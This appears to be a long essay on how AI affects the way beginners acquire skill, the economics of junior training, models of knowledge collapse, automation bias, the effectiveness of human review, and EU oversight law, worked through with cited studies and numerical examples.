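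The effect of AI on a beginner's learning also depends on what the beginner would be doing without it. AI took practice away from the Turkish students, who would have been solving problems, and from the engineers, who would have been fixing their own mistakes. It gave new support workers instruction, because they would otherwise have talked to the same customers with less guidance. They also saw at once whether a suggested reply had satisfied the customer, and their job is partly to remember good replies, whereas a mathematics student has to solve problems she has never seen. By this account, a trainee radiologist is in some danger, because her software gives an answer without explaining it and she may wait months to find out whether it was right.

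### How junior work pays for training

Even a beginner who would learn well from AI needs an employer willing to train her. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the trainee as soon as she becomes useful. Few beginners can afford to pay for the training themselves, so in many professions they work in exchange for it. Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's review of contracts at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers her salary and makes teaching her worthwhile. Now that AI can review a contract in minutes, she has less work to offer in exchange for training.

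Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives. In a simplified version of their model, a junior lawyer works for a partner for T years, for no more than her living costs, until she knows everything the partner knows and can produce Y a year. She could leave early and work for herself with what she has learned so far. To keep her, the partner has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. If the interest rate is r, her output after t years can be at most

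y(t) = Y × e^(−r(T − t)).

The partner keeps this output, whose total value at the start is T × Y × e^(−rT). A longer training period gives the partner more years of work, but the junior has to begin at a lower level or she will leave. The partner does best with T = 1/r, and the junior's output then starts at Y/e, where e is about 2.718.

Suppose that a fully trained lawyer produces $500,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%. Training lasts ten years, the junior starts by producing $184,000 a year, and the arrangement is worth $1.84 million to the partner who trains her. If an AI can do $300,000 worth of legal work a year by itself, nobody needs a junior who produces less than that, so the partner has to bring her up to that level straight away and has less left to teach. Training then lasts about five years and is worth $1.53 million to the partner. If the AI can do $450,000 worth, training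 lasts about a year and is worth $0.47 million, which may not cover the cost of recruiting and supervising her.

AI can also make experts more productive. If the same AI raised a trained lawyer's output to $1.5 million, training would last ten years again and be worth $5.5 million. So the outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, a fully trained person's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. When the ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI may end it. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that universities could help by teaching general principles well enough for graduates to start above the AI's level.

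In this model, the partner could pass on knowledge instantly but chooses to do it slowly. This describes tacit knowledge poorly. If junior lawyers acquire judgement by reading hundreds of dull contracts, a partner cannot start them at a higher level once AI does that reading.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that workers learn only from the tasks they do. A firm that automates junior tasks reduces the supply of future managers for its whole industry, but it ignores most of that loss because its trainees could have gone to work for other firms. Managers also use AI to create new tasks, and juniors can learn from some of these. The economy can therefore settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create more tasks, juniors learn faster, and more of them become skilled managers. In the other, firms automate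 most junior work, and cheaper AI leads to a "human-capital trap" in which nobody learns on the job. A general tax on AI would discourage useful spending as well as harmful spending, so Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC is holding back from automating some junior work to preserve training and judgement, according to The National's *Hidden cost of replacing junior talent with AI* (2026). A smaller firm that expected to lose its trainees to PwC would have less reason to do the same.

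### The decline in junior hiring

Firms have been hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that entry-level hiring had fallen sharply since late 2022 in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or rising (cited by Afrouzi and colleagues). Stasenko, in *The Phenomenology of the Senior*, cites Anthropic's estimate that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 14%. In a survey of recent US graduates, the share in full-time work fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to 55% in 2025 (Systematically Biased's *AI, Productivity and Apprenticeship*).

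AI is not the only possible cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after interest rates had risen steeply for a year and just as technology firms were cutting back from their 2021 hiring spree. The graduate survey covers every kind of job, so it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy. Garicano thinks AI is partly to blame, but he cites similar figures and calls them the weakest type of correlation.

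Comparing older and younger workers in the same occupation is more informative, because a slump that hit everyone equally would not produce a gap between them. But firms that need to save money usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so an ordinary slump also hurts the young most. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI helps separate the two causes, but programming is both highly exposed and one of the fields that had overhired. AI has probably reduced junior hiring, but these figures cannot show by how much.

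McKinsey cites a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to reduce hiring. Such expectations are weak evidence of what employers will do. A third of employers in the same survey said that AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. Hiring figures would not show this, because a junior who is hired but no longer does those tasks still counts as a recruit.

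A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. If a profession whose members work for 30 years suddenly halved its intake, it would be only a sixth smaller after ten years. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains from AI come largely from people who built their expertise before AI existed, and so know what to ask it and when to doubt the answer. On this view, a firm could stop training juniors today and still see excellent results for years.

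### The knowledge collapse model

The loss discussed so far is of trained people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask whether AI could also shrink the knowledge that people share. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the case. A doctor, for example, has to know how diseases work and what is wrong with the patient in front of her. In the model, knowledge about the patient is worthless without the general knowledge to make sense of it.

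When a doctor works hard on a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what her profession knows, perhaps by discussing the case or publishing it. In deciding how hard to work, she weighs the benefit of understanding her patient but ignores her contribution to general knowledge, which mostly benefits other people. Doctors would therefore learn too little even without AI.

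The AI in the model gives advice about the individual patient. Leaving out constants, the doctor chooses her effort h so that

h = [G(X) × g(s + h + τ)]^ε.

Here X is the stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that it is good enough for the decision. Her information about the patient is s + h + τ, where s is what she would know anyway, h is what she learns by effort and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The function g is the value of a little more information, which falls as she gets more. The expression in brackets is thus her reward for extra effort, and ε measures how strongly she responds to it. If ε is 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts her effort by about a third. Better advice raises τ, which lowers the reward, so she learns less for herself.

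General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. From one period to the next it changes according to

1/(new X) = 1/(X + cH) + d,

where H is everyone's effort combined, c is the share of it that reaches the common stock, and d is how fast knowledge dates. With d at 0.1, a contribution cH of 5 each period keeps X at 5. If AI halves the contribution to 2.5, X falls towards 3.9. But doctors with less general knowledge get less out of studying each case, so they cut their effort further and X falls again.

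This decline stops if ε is below 4 and continues if it is above 4. When X is already small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter, and the reward for effort to about 71% of what it was. If ε is 2, people respond by halving their effort, which is still more than enough, and X recovers. If ε is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and X shrinks to nothing.

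Above that line, a society can keep its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount needed. Past a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough, and general knowledge disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. Shortly before that point, people also know less about their own cases than they did with a less accurate AI, because their own learning falls by more than the advice improves.

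When ε is below 4, there is no such trap and general knowledge cannot collapse suddenly, but it still declines as the advice becomes more accurate. At first, people gain more from the better advice than they lose from the decline in general knowledge. Eventually the loss is larger, and as the advice approaches perfection, general knowledge gradually falls towards zero here too.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a government could improve welfare by deliberately making AI's advice less accurate. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the government would first have to suppress the advice entirely until people had rebuilt that knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that no company has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that a country leading in AI would have little interest in such a rule. They prefer the model's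 other remedy, better sharing of what people learn, which always helps in the model and doesn't require anyone to weaken an AI.

### Does the collapse model fit the world?

The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge fits doctors better than patients. A patient who takes the right antibiotic recovers whether or not she has heard of bacteria. If an AI supplies both the general knowledge and the advice, its user doesn't have to learn either. But somebody still has to discover that the antibiotic works, so the model's argument then applies to the knowledge the AI draws on rather than to what its users know.

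An AI might make such discoveries itself, but the basic model assumes it cannot. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the weakest assumption. AlphaFold's predictions have already drawn biologists to little-studied proteins, and the new spanning tree algorithm came almost entirely from an AI. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. In that version, general knowledge never falls to zero, though better advice still reduces it.

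But the amount AI discovers would probably not stay fixed as its advice improved, since the same general-purpose models now give advice and prove theorems. Kallel and El Louadi add a term for discoveries that grow with the AI's accuracy. If the term is large enough, better AI increases general knowledge and prevents the collapse. In mathematics it may already be large enough. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can produce genuinely new results where a computer can check them, as in games and formal proofs. Their model fits better in fields such as medicine, where checking a new idea may mean following patients for years.

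AI can also help people pool what they know, for example by helping a busy clinician turn an odd case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their conclusion still holds only if pooling improves slowly enough relative to the advice. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that a system that pools knowledge does not reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly on people's beliefs, while systems trained on local or topic-specific data do.

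Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations do not overlap, so no older people are around to teach the young. Real professions also include people who study because they enjoy it. If a small group kept learning regardless of the reward, the effect in the equations would be the same as that of an AI that adds a fixed amount of knowledge, so the stock of knowledge could become small but would not vanish.

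Nobody has measured ε. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low for doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences and reputations depend on what they know, and higher where nobody checks what people know. A value above 4 would be very high compared with labour economists' estimates of how working hours respond to wages, most of which are below 1. Learning could respond more than hours do, because employers can see whether people are at work but can't see whether they are thinking.

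The best evidence that people have stopped sharing knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. Many programmers were taking their problems to a chatbot instead, where no other programmer could read the answer. Kallel and El Louadi warn that the knowledge may have moved into private chats and company documents instead of disappearing. They also argue that if the collapse has begun, AI advice should eventually get worse in the fields where people have stopped contributing. But coding agents have improved enormously since 2022, perhaps because a computer can test whether a program runs without human help.

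## Whether people can oversee work they no longer do

Automatic tests can show that a program runs, but not that it does what its users need. A person usually has to judge that, and she may not have written a program herself for months. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains why this could be a problem. Overseeing a machine takes expertise, which people keep by practising, but the machine now does the work that gave them practice. Oversight therefore weakens, most of all where the machine is best, because people hand over the most work there.

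The evidence that experts lose skill is mixed, because AI may not have caused the drop in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate. The premise that overseeing a task takes the same expertise as doing it has had less attention, and it holds for only some kinds of work.

### Bainbridge's control rooms

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. Engineers had automated these plants partly because they thought operators were unreliable. But they left operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

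Taking over manual control is hard for someone out of practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections. She also has to act before she has a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she needs more skill than usual.

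Monitoring the system is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The company installed the computer because it made better decisions than she did, so she has no obvious way to tell which of them are wrong.

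She also expected that beginners would never acquire the skill. The automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would not have that experience. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators would see too few faults to learn much from them.

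Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to a radiologist checking reports. Much of it concerns emergencies, and she noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time. Her worry about people taking over from automation therefore applies mainly to fallback, while her worry about people monitoring it applies directly to oversight. Psychologists have since tested the worry about monitoring many times.

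### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag. In flight-simulator studies cited by the World Economic Forum, professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when they had the information they needed to catch the machine's mistake. That figure alone does not show that automation caused the errors, since pilots without it might have missed the same things. Linda Skitka and colleagues made that comparison in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task. Students with only the instruments responded correctly to 97% of events, while those who also had an automated aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to report.

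People also follow advice that is plainly wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better with wrong suggestions (24.8%). Very experienced ones rated 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

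Experience helped, which supports the premise that oversight takes expertise. But part of each drop reflects the loss of good advice, because the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestions. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The AI's error rate in the mammogram study, 30% after the first ten, was also far higher than a hospital would accept. This could make the results look worse than real practice, because readers had more errors to fall for, or better, because they had more reason to become suspicious of the tool.

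Knowing about AI's weaknesses is not enough to protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got sound ones. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

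Automation bias is much weaker in some experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. People in each group switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in fewer than 10% of cases. The study did not count problems that people missed because the AI had not mentioned them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

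Some of those causes are easy to change. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people checked labels suggested by an AI, participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A hospital whose software accepts a report with one click but requires a written reason for a change is therefore encouraging its radiologists to agree. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

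Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance and keeps them in practice, but it uses up the time the machine was meant to save.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 other experiments on what happens when automation fails outright. More automation generally improved performance while the machine worked and worsened it when the machine failed. Performance suffered most from failures when the machine had been choosing the action, not just analysing information. This suggests that a radiologist would be better prepared for the failures of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram than for those of software that writes the conclusion for her to sign.

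### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with pencil and paper. Checking that 83 × 97 works takes under a minute, and even someone who could never have found the answer can be certain it is right. Similarly, a child can check every row, column and box of a completed sudoku. Checking a proof takes more training, but still much less than finding one. Khanna and his co-authors verified a spanning tree algorithm that specialists had failed to discover for decades.

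In all of these cases, everything the checker needs is on the page, but that is not true when something is missing. Suppose a patient leaves hospital after a heart attack with a list of five drugs, all correct and at the right dose, but should also have been given a sixth. A doctor who reads down the list will find nothing wrong. To notice the missing drug, the doctor has to work out independently what the list should contain, which is most of the work of writing it. The Air Force's AI battle plans had similar errors, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather.

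AI may make such omissions more common. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical findings they would otherwise report. If a doctor asks only about a broken rib, for instance, the model could fail to mention a shadow on the lung. The paper argues that a doctor who trusts the model is unlikely to find the shadow herself.

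AI systems can make checking easier by marking which parts of an answer are less likely to be right, as AlphaFold does with its confidence scores. But these scores cover only what is in the answer. If a system leaves a drug off a list, the scores for the other drugs won't reveal the omission. A checklist can reveal it if whoever wrote the checklist included that drug.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises research on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. When checking is hard, a fluent explanation mostly gives people another reason to agree with the machine.

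Overseeing a task requires practice at it to the extent that the checker has to redo the task. People can run and time an algorithm without ever having designed one, but they cannot reliably tell that a treatment plan after a heart attack is incomplete if they have never planned such treatment themselves.

### When review adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches most of a machine's errors can make its results worse. Suppose the machine is wrong in 3% of cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 300 errors, and she corrects 180 of them, leaving 120. But she also overturns 485 of the 9,700 correct answers. The total is now 605 errors, which raises the error rate from 3% to 6.05%.

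As in chess, a person's review helps only if it adds fewer errors than it removes. If e is the machine's error rate, s the share of its errors that she catches and f the share of correct answers that she overturns, that means

f(1 − e) < se.

For the reviewer above, the left side is 0.0485 and the right side is 0.018. The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. With s at 60% and f at 5%, she improves the results only if the machine is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases.

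Some errors do more harm than others, however. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the condition becomes f(1 − e) < kse. Suppose k is 10, which might be the case if the machine's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are needless extra tests. Without review, the 300 errors do 3,000 units of harm. With review, the 120 remaining errors do 1,200 and the 485 wrong reversals do 485, for a total of 1,685. Review therefore cuts the harm by 44%, even though it raises the number of errors from 300 to 605.

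| Machine's error rate | Most correct answers a reviewer can overturn if all errors are equal | The same if missed errors are ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 3% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The table assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of errors. If a missed error counts as ten times worse than overturning a correct answer, the reviewer can overturn ten times as many correct answers before doing more harm than good. That limit falls as the machine makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer who overturns 5% of correct answers does more harm than good whether missed errors count equally or ten times as much.

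If the reviewer lost skill and caught only 30% of errors, the harm with k at 10 would be 2,585 units, so her review would prevent 415 units instead of 1,315. If automation bias led her to approve everything, s and f would both be zero. The machine's results would then be unchanged, which is better than doubling the errors, but the hospital would still be paying her salary and patients would still believe that a doctor had checked their scans.

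A hospital can do better by letting her question an answer without overturning it. In the example, she would query 665 cases out of 10,000. If a further test gave the right answer 90% of the time, it would fix 162 of the 180 errors she had spotted and wrongly change about 49 of the 485 correct answers she had queried. The error rate would fall to about 1.9%, but the hospital would have to run 665 further tests.

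Reviewers' real values of s and f are mostly unknown, but a 2024 trial shows that doctors can gain little from a machine that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Those with access could consult the model as they liked, so the trial does not show whether they lost most of its advantage by overruling good answers or by asking poor questions.

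### What can replace an expert's review

Mathematics has the most complete substitute for human checking. An author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step in the same way, however long the proof is and however famous its author. This is how a computer could check OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when almost no human understood it.

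People still have to state the right theorem. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a sorting program works and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list would satisfy this theorem, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The theorem should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An expert has much less work to do reading a two-line theorem than a hundred-page proof, but the mistake here is an omission, and inexperienced readers tend to miss omissions.

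Outside mathematics, an experiment can show that an answer is wrong even if nobody understands how the machine reached it. Crystallographers can test AlphaFold's predictions this way, but they still need a laboratory, the skill to run it and a sense of which predictions are worth testing. Some answers take too long to test, such as a claim that a treatment given now will prevent illness 20 years later.

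Auditing a sample takes the same expertise as full review, but fewer experts. If a hospital's radiologists re-read 20 mammograms a week, they can take their time and work without seeing the machine's answer. In a year they will re-read about 1,000. By the usual rule of thumb, if they find no errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases. That assumes they catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to 3/(0.6 × 1,000), or 0.5%, so auditors who have lost skill make the machine look better than it is. An audit also doesn't help patients outside the sample until somebody acts on its results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) nevertheless proposes audits as a substitute for full review in AI research, where agents already produce more code than people can read.

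A second AI system can check every case. If two systems are each wrong 3% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.09% of cases. They disagree in about 5.8%, and a person can review those. But if the second system also gets half of the first system's errors wrong, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about 17 times as many, and nobody gets a warning when they give the same wrong answer. Two models trained on much the same data could easily share that many errors.

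*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a version of this idea in a trial with 72 physicians. They judged six cases with the help of ChatGPT, and the researchers planted serious errors in its recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other companies' models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the gain could be small. The traffic light may also work less well on mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, because other models are more likely to make those mistakes too.

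The second system also has to judge each case independently. *Trusting the Tool* found that AI models auditing code for security flaws deferred to another program's assurances, much as people defer to AI. So it is safer not to show the second system the first one's answer. People still have to settle disagreements, which will include many of the hardest cases. An expert who sees only these disagreements has to solve difficult problems without the routine cases that once kept her in practice.

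### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers have tried several of these substitutes together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes a programmer proposes to add to the shared code. Normally a colleague reads a pull request before the company accepts it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

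Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. He and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI, but could not tell how much of the rest AI had caused. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its reviewers only 1.5 times. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21%, down from about 39%. Both before and after, a person approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

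Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the 21% that received commented reviews amounted to about 1.7 times as many as before. People were therefore not reviewing less in total, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Two measures gave no sign that more bad code was getting through. The share of pull requests that were reversions, in which programmers undo a change they had accepted, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results are also consistent with much human review having caught little, or with AI reviewers catching what people no longer did.

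But programmers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem soon enough and undoing the change is the easiest solution. The number of reversions therefore doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has found, code that works but will be hard to change in three years, or faults that programmers repair with a new change because too much other code already depends on the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests (at the level of AI use in April 2026). He and his colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer faults, which would keep reversions low even if the code were no better.

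Programmers also review one another's changes to learn how the company's system works, and counting faults doesn't measure that learning. An engineer who approves changes without reading them will know less about the system when it fails and she has to repair it.

This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may have changed less. Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents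 existed, and it later fell below 30%. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

The remaining human reviewers rely on AI as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. AI may help them review faster and better. But if an AI has misunderstood what a program should do, a similar AI may make the same mistake when explaining the program to the reviewer.

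### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It does not cover systems that are only for military use, such as battle-planning software. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police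 and border control.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using mammogram software from 2026 as long as its design did not change significantly. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

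Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that make AI systems. The organisations that use them have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the focus on makers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. The trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI suggests that awareness would not be enough even if regulators could enforce that duty.

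Formal review requires only that a person with the right to object has looked at the decision, or at least signed it. For the review to be effective, she must be likely to catch a serious error without introducing too many of her own. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect someone, and regulators do not accept a token human check as a way around this. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant facts.

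An inspector can easily confirm that a reviewer signed off on a decision, but it is much harder to establish whether the review was effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess effectiveness. Based on the review formula, a test could measure the share of errors a reviewer catches and the share of correct answers she overturns. A hospital could estimate the first by planting errors. If a radiologist caught 18 out of 30, her true rate would probably lie between about 42% and 78%, which is enough to tell a careful reader from one who signs everything. Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a system if somebody artificially makes it fail more often. A hospital would therefore have to tell its radiologists that it was planting errors, and they would probably look harder once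 they knew, at least for a while.

Article 14 does not require such a test, or any practice working without AI. A radiologist who has not read a scan unaided for ten years could still be the human overseer, as long as the hospital considers her competent.

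## Which skills and decisions are worth keeping

Keeping radiologists able to read scans unaided costs a hospital money every year, and if its software reads scans better than they do, the hospital needs a reason to spend that money. The common view that people should stop doing whatever a machine does better is justified if four conditions hold. The machine has to be better at everything the task was for, including anything people learned from it or enjoyed about it. It has to stay available at a price they can afford. People have to be able to check its work without having the skill themselves. And no other ability they need can depend on the skill.

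### Arithmetic, maps and flying by hand

Exact mental arithmetic meets nearly every condition for a skill that people can safely give up. Calculators are fast and accurate, cost almost nothing and work without a network, and anyone whose calculator breaks can use a phone. But people press the wrong keys, so checking the answer still takes some skill. Someone who types 38 × 520 instead of 38 × 52 will get 19,760, and she can catch the mistake by estimating that the answer should be near 40 × 50, or 2,000. A nurse uses the same skill to notice that a dose looks ten times too big. Most adults can therefore give up long multiplication, but they should keep the ability to estimate.

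Map reading is harder to judge because people need it for different purposes. A navigation app finds faster routes than a driver with a map because it has traffic data. But batteries run out, and an enemy can jam satellite signals. A driver whose app fails in a city might lose half an hour, while a walker on a mountain in fog could die. Around 2015, the US Navy resumed teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, partly because it worried about attacks on satellites. Drivers also choose the wrong destination when several towns share a name, such as Newport, and only those who roughly know the way will notice before they arrive.

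The stakes are much higher with an airliner. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that in a sample of three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. It also credits new cockpit technology with reducing the rate of fatal accidents. But an autopilot can stop working without warning. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

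A pilot's other technical skills may also depend on manual flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls it their foundation in *Flightpath Management* (2022). That is a regulator's judgement, not an experimental result, but the risk of sudden failure alone would justify keeping the skill. An aircraft that could land itself after any failure would remove most of that justification.

### The case for letting go

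Keeping people in charge can cause deaths that AI would prevent. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars caused half as many deaths per mile, replacing all human driving with them would save about 20,000 lives a year. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes people in the AI industry who generalize from this example. They argue that refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

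Their argument is also strong in medicine. Suppose a machine diagnoses 95% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 85%. If a hospital with 50,000 patients a year had its doctors diagnose a tenth of them to stay in practice, about 500 more patients a year would be misdiagnosed. Few patients would volunteer to be in that tenth. And if machines had always made the diagnoses, hardly anyone would propose giving the job to doctors and tripling the number of errors.

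Practice also takes time. A doctor who spends a day a month on work that a machine does better could spend that day with patients who are frightened or confused. The fallback also doesn't have to be human, since a second program from another company may do the job better than a doctor who is out of practice. People who insist that a skill is essential often have that skill themselves.

This argument is very strong against keeping worse human decisions, but much weaker against keeping the skill, because people can often practise without deciding anything. A radiologist could read 20 scans a week before seeing the software's reports, which the hospital would still send out as usual. At three minutes a scan, this would take her an hour a week and harm no patients, though she might not concentrate as hard when nothing depended on her answer. Surgeons cannot practise this way as easily, because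 two of them cannot separately perform the same operation on the same patient, and a simulator is only partly like a body.

### Insurance against failure

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year to keep its staff practised enough to take over from a machine, and the machine fails in 2% of years. If practised staff would prevent a loss of L when the machine fails, practice saves the firm an average of 0.02 × L a year. The savings exceed the $1 million cost only if L is more than $50 million.

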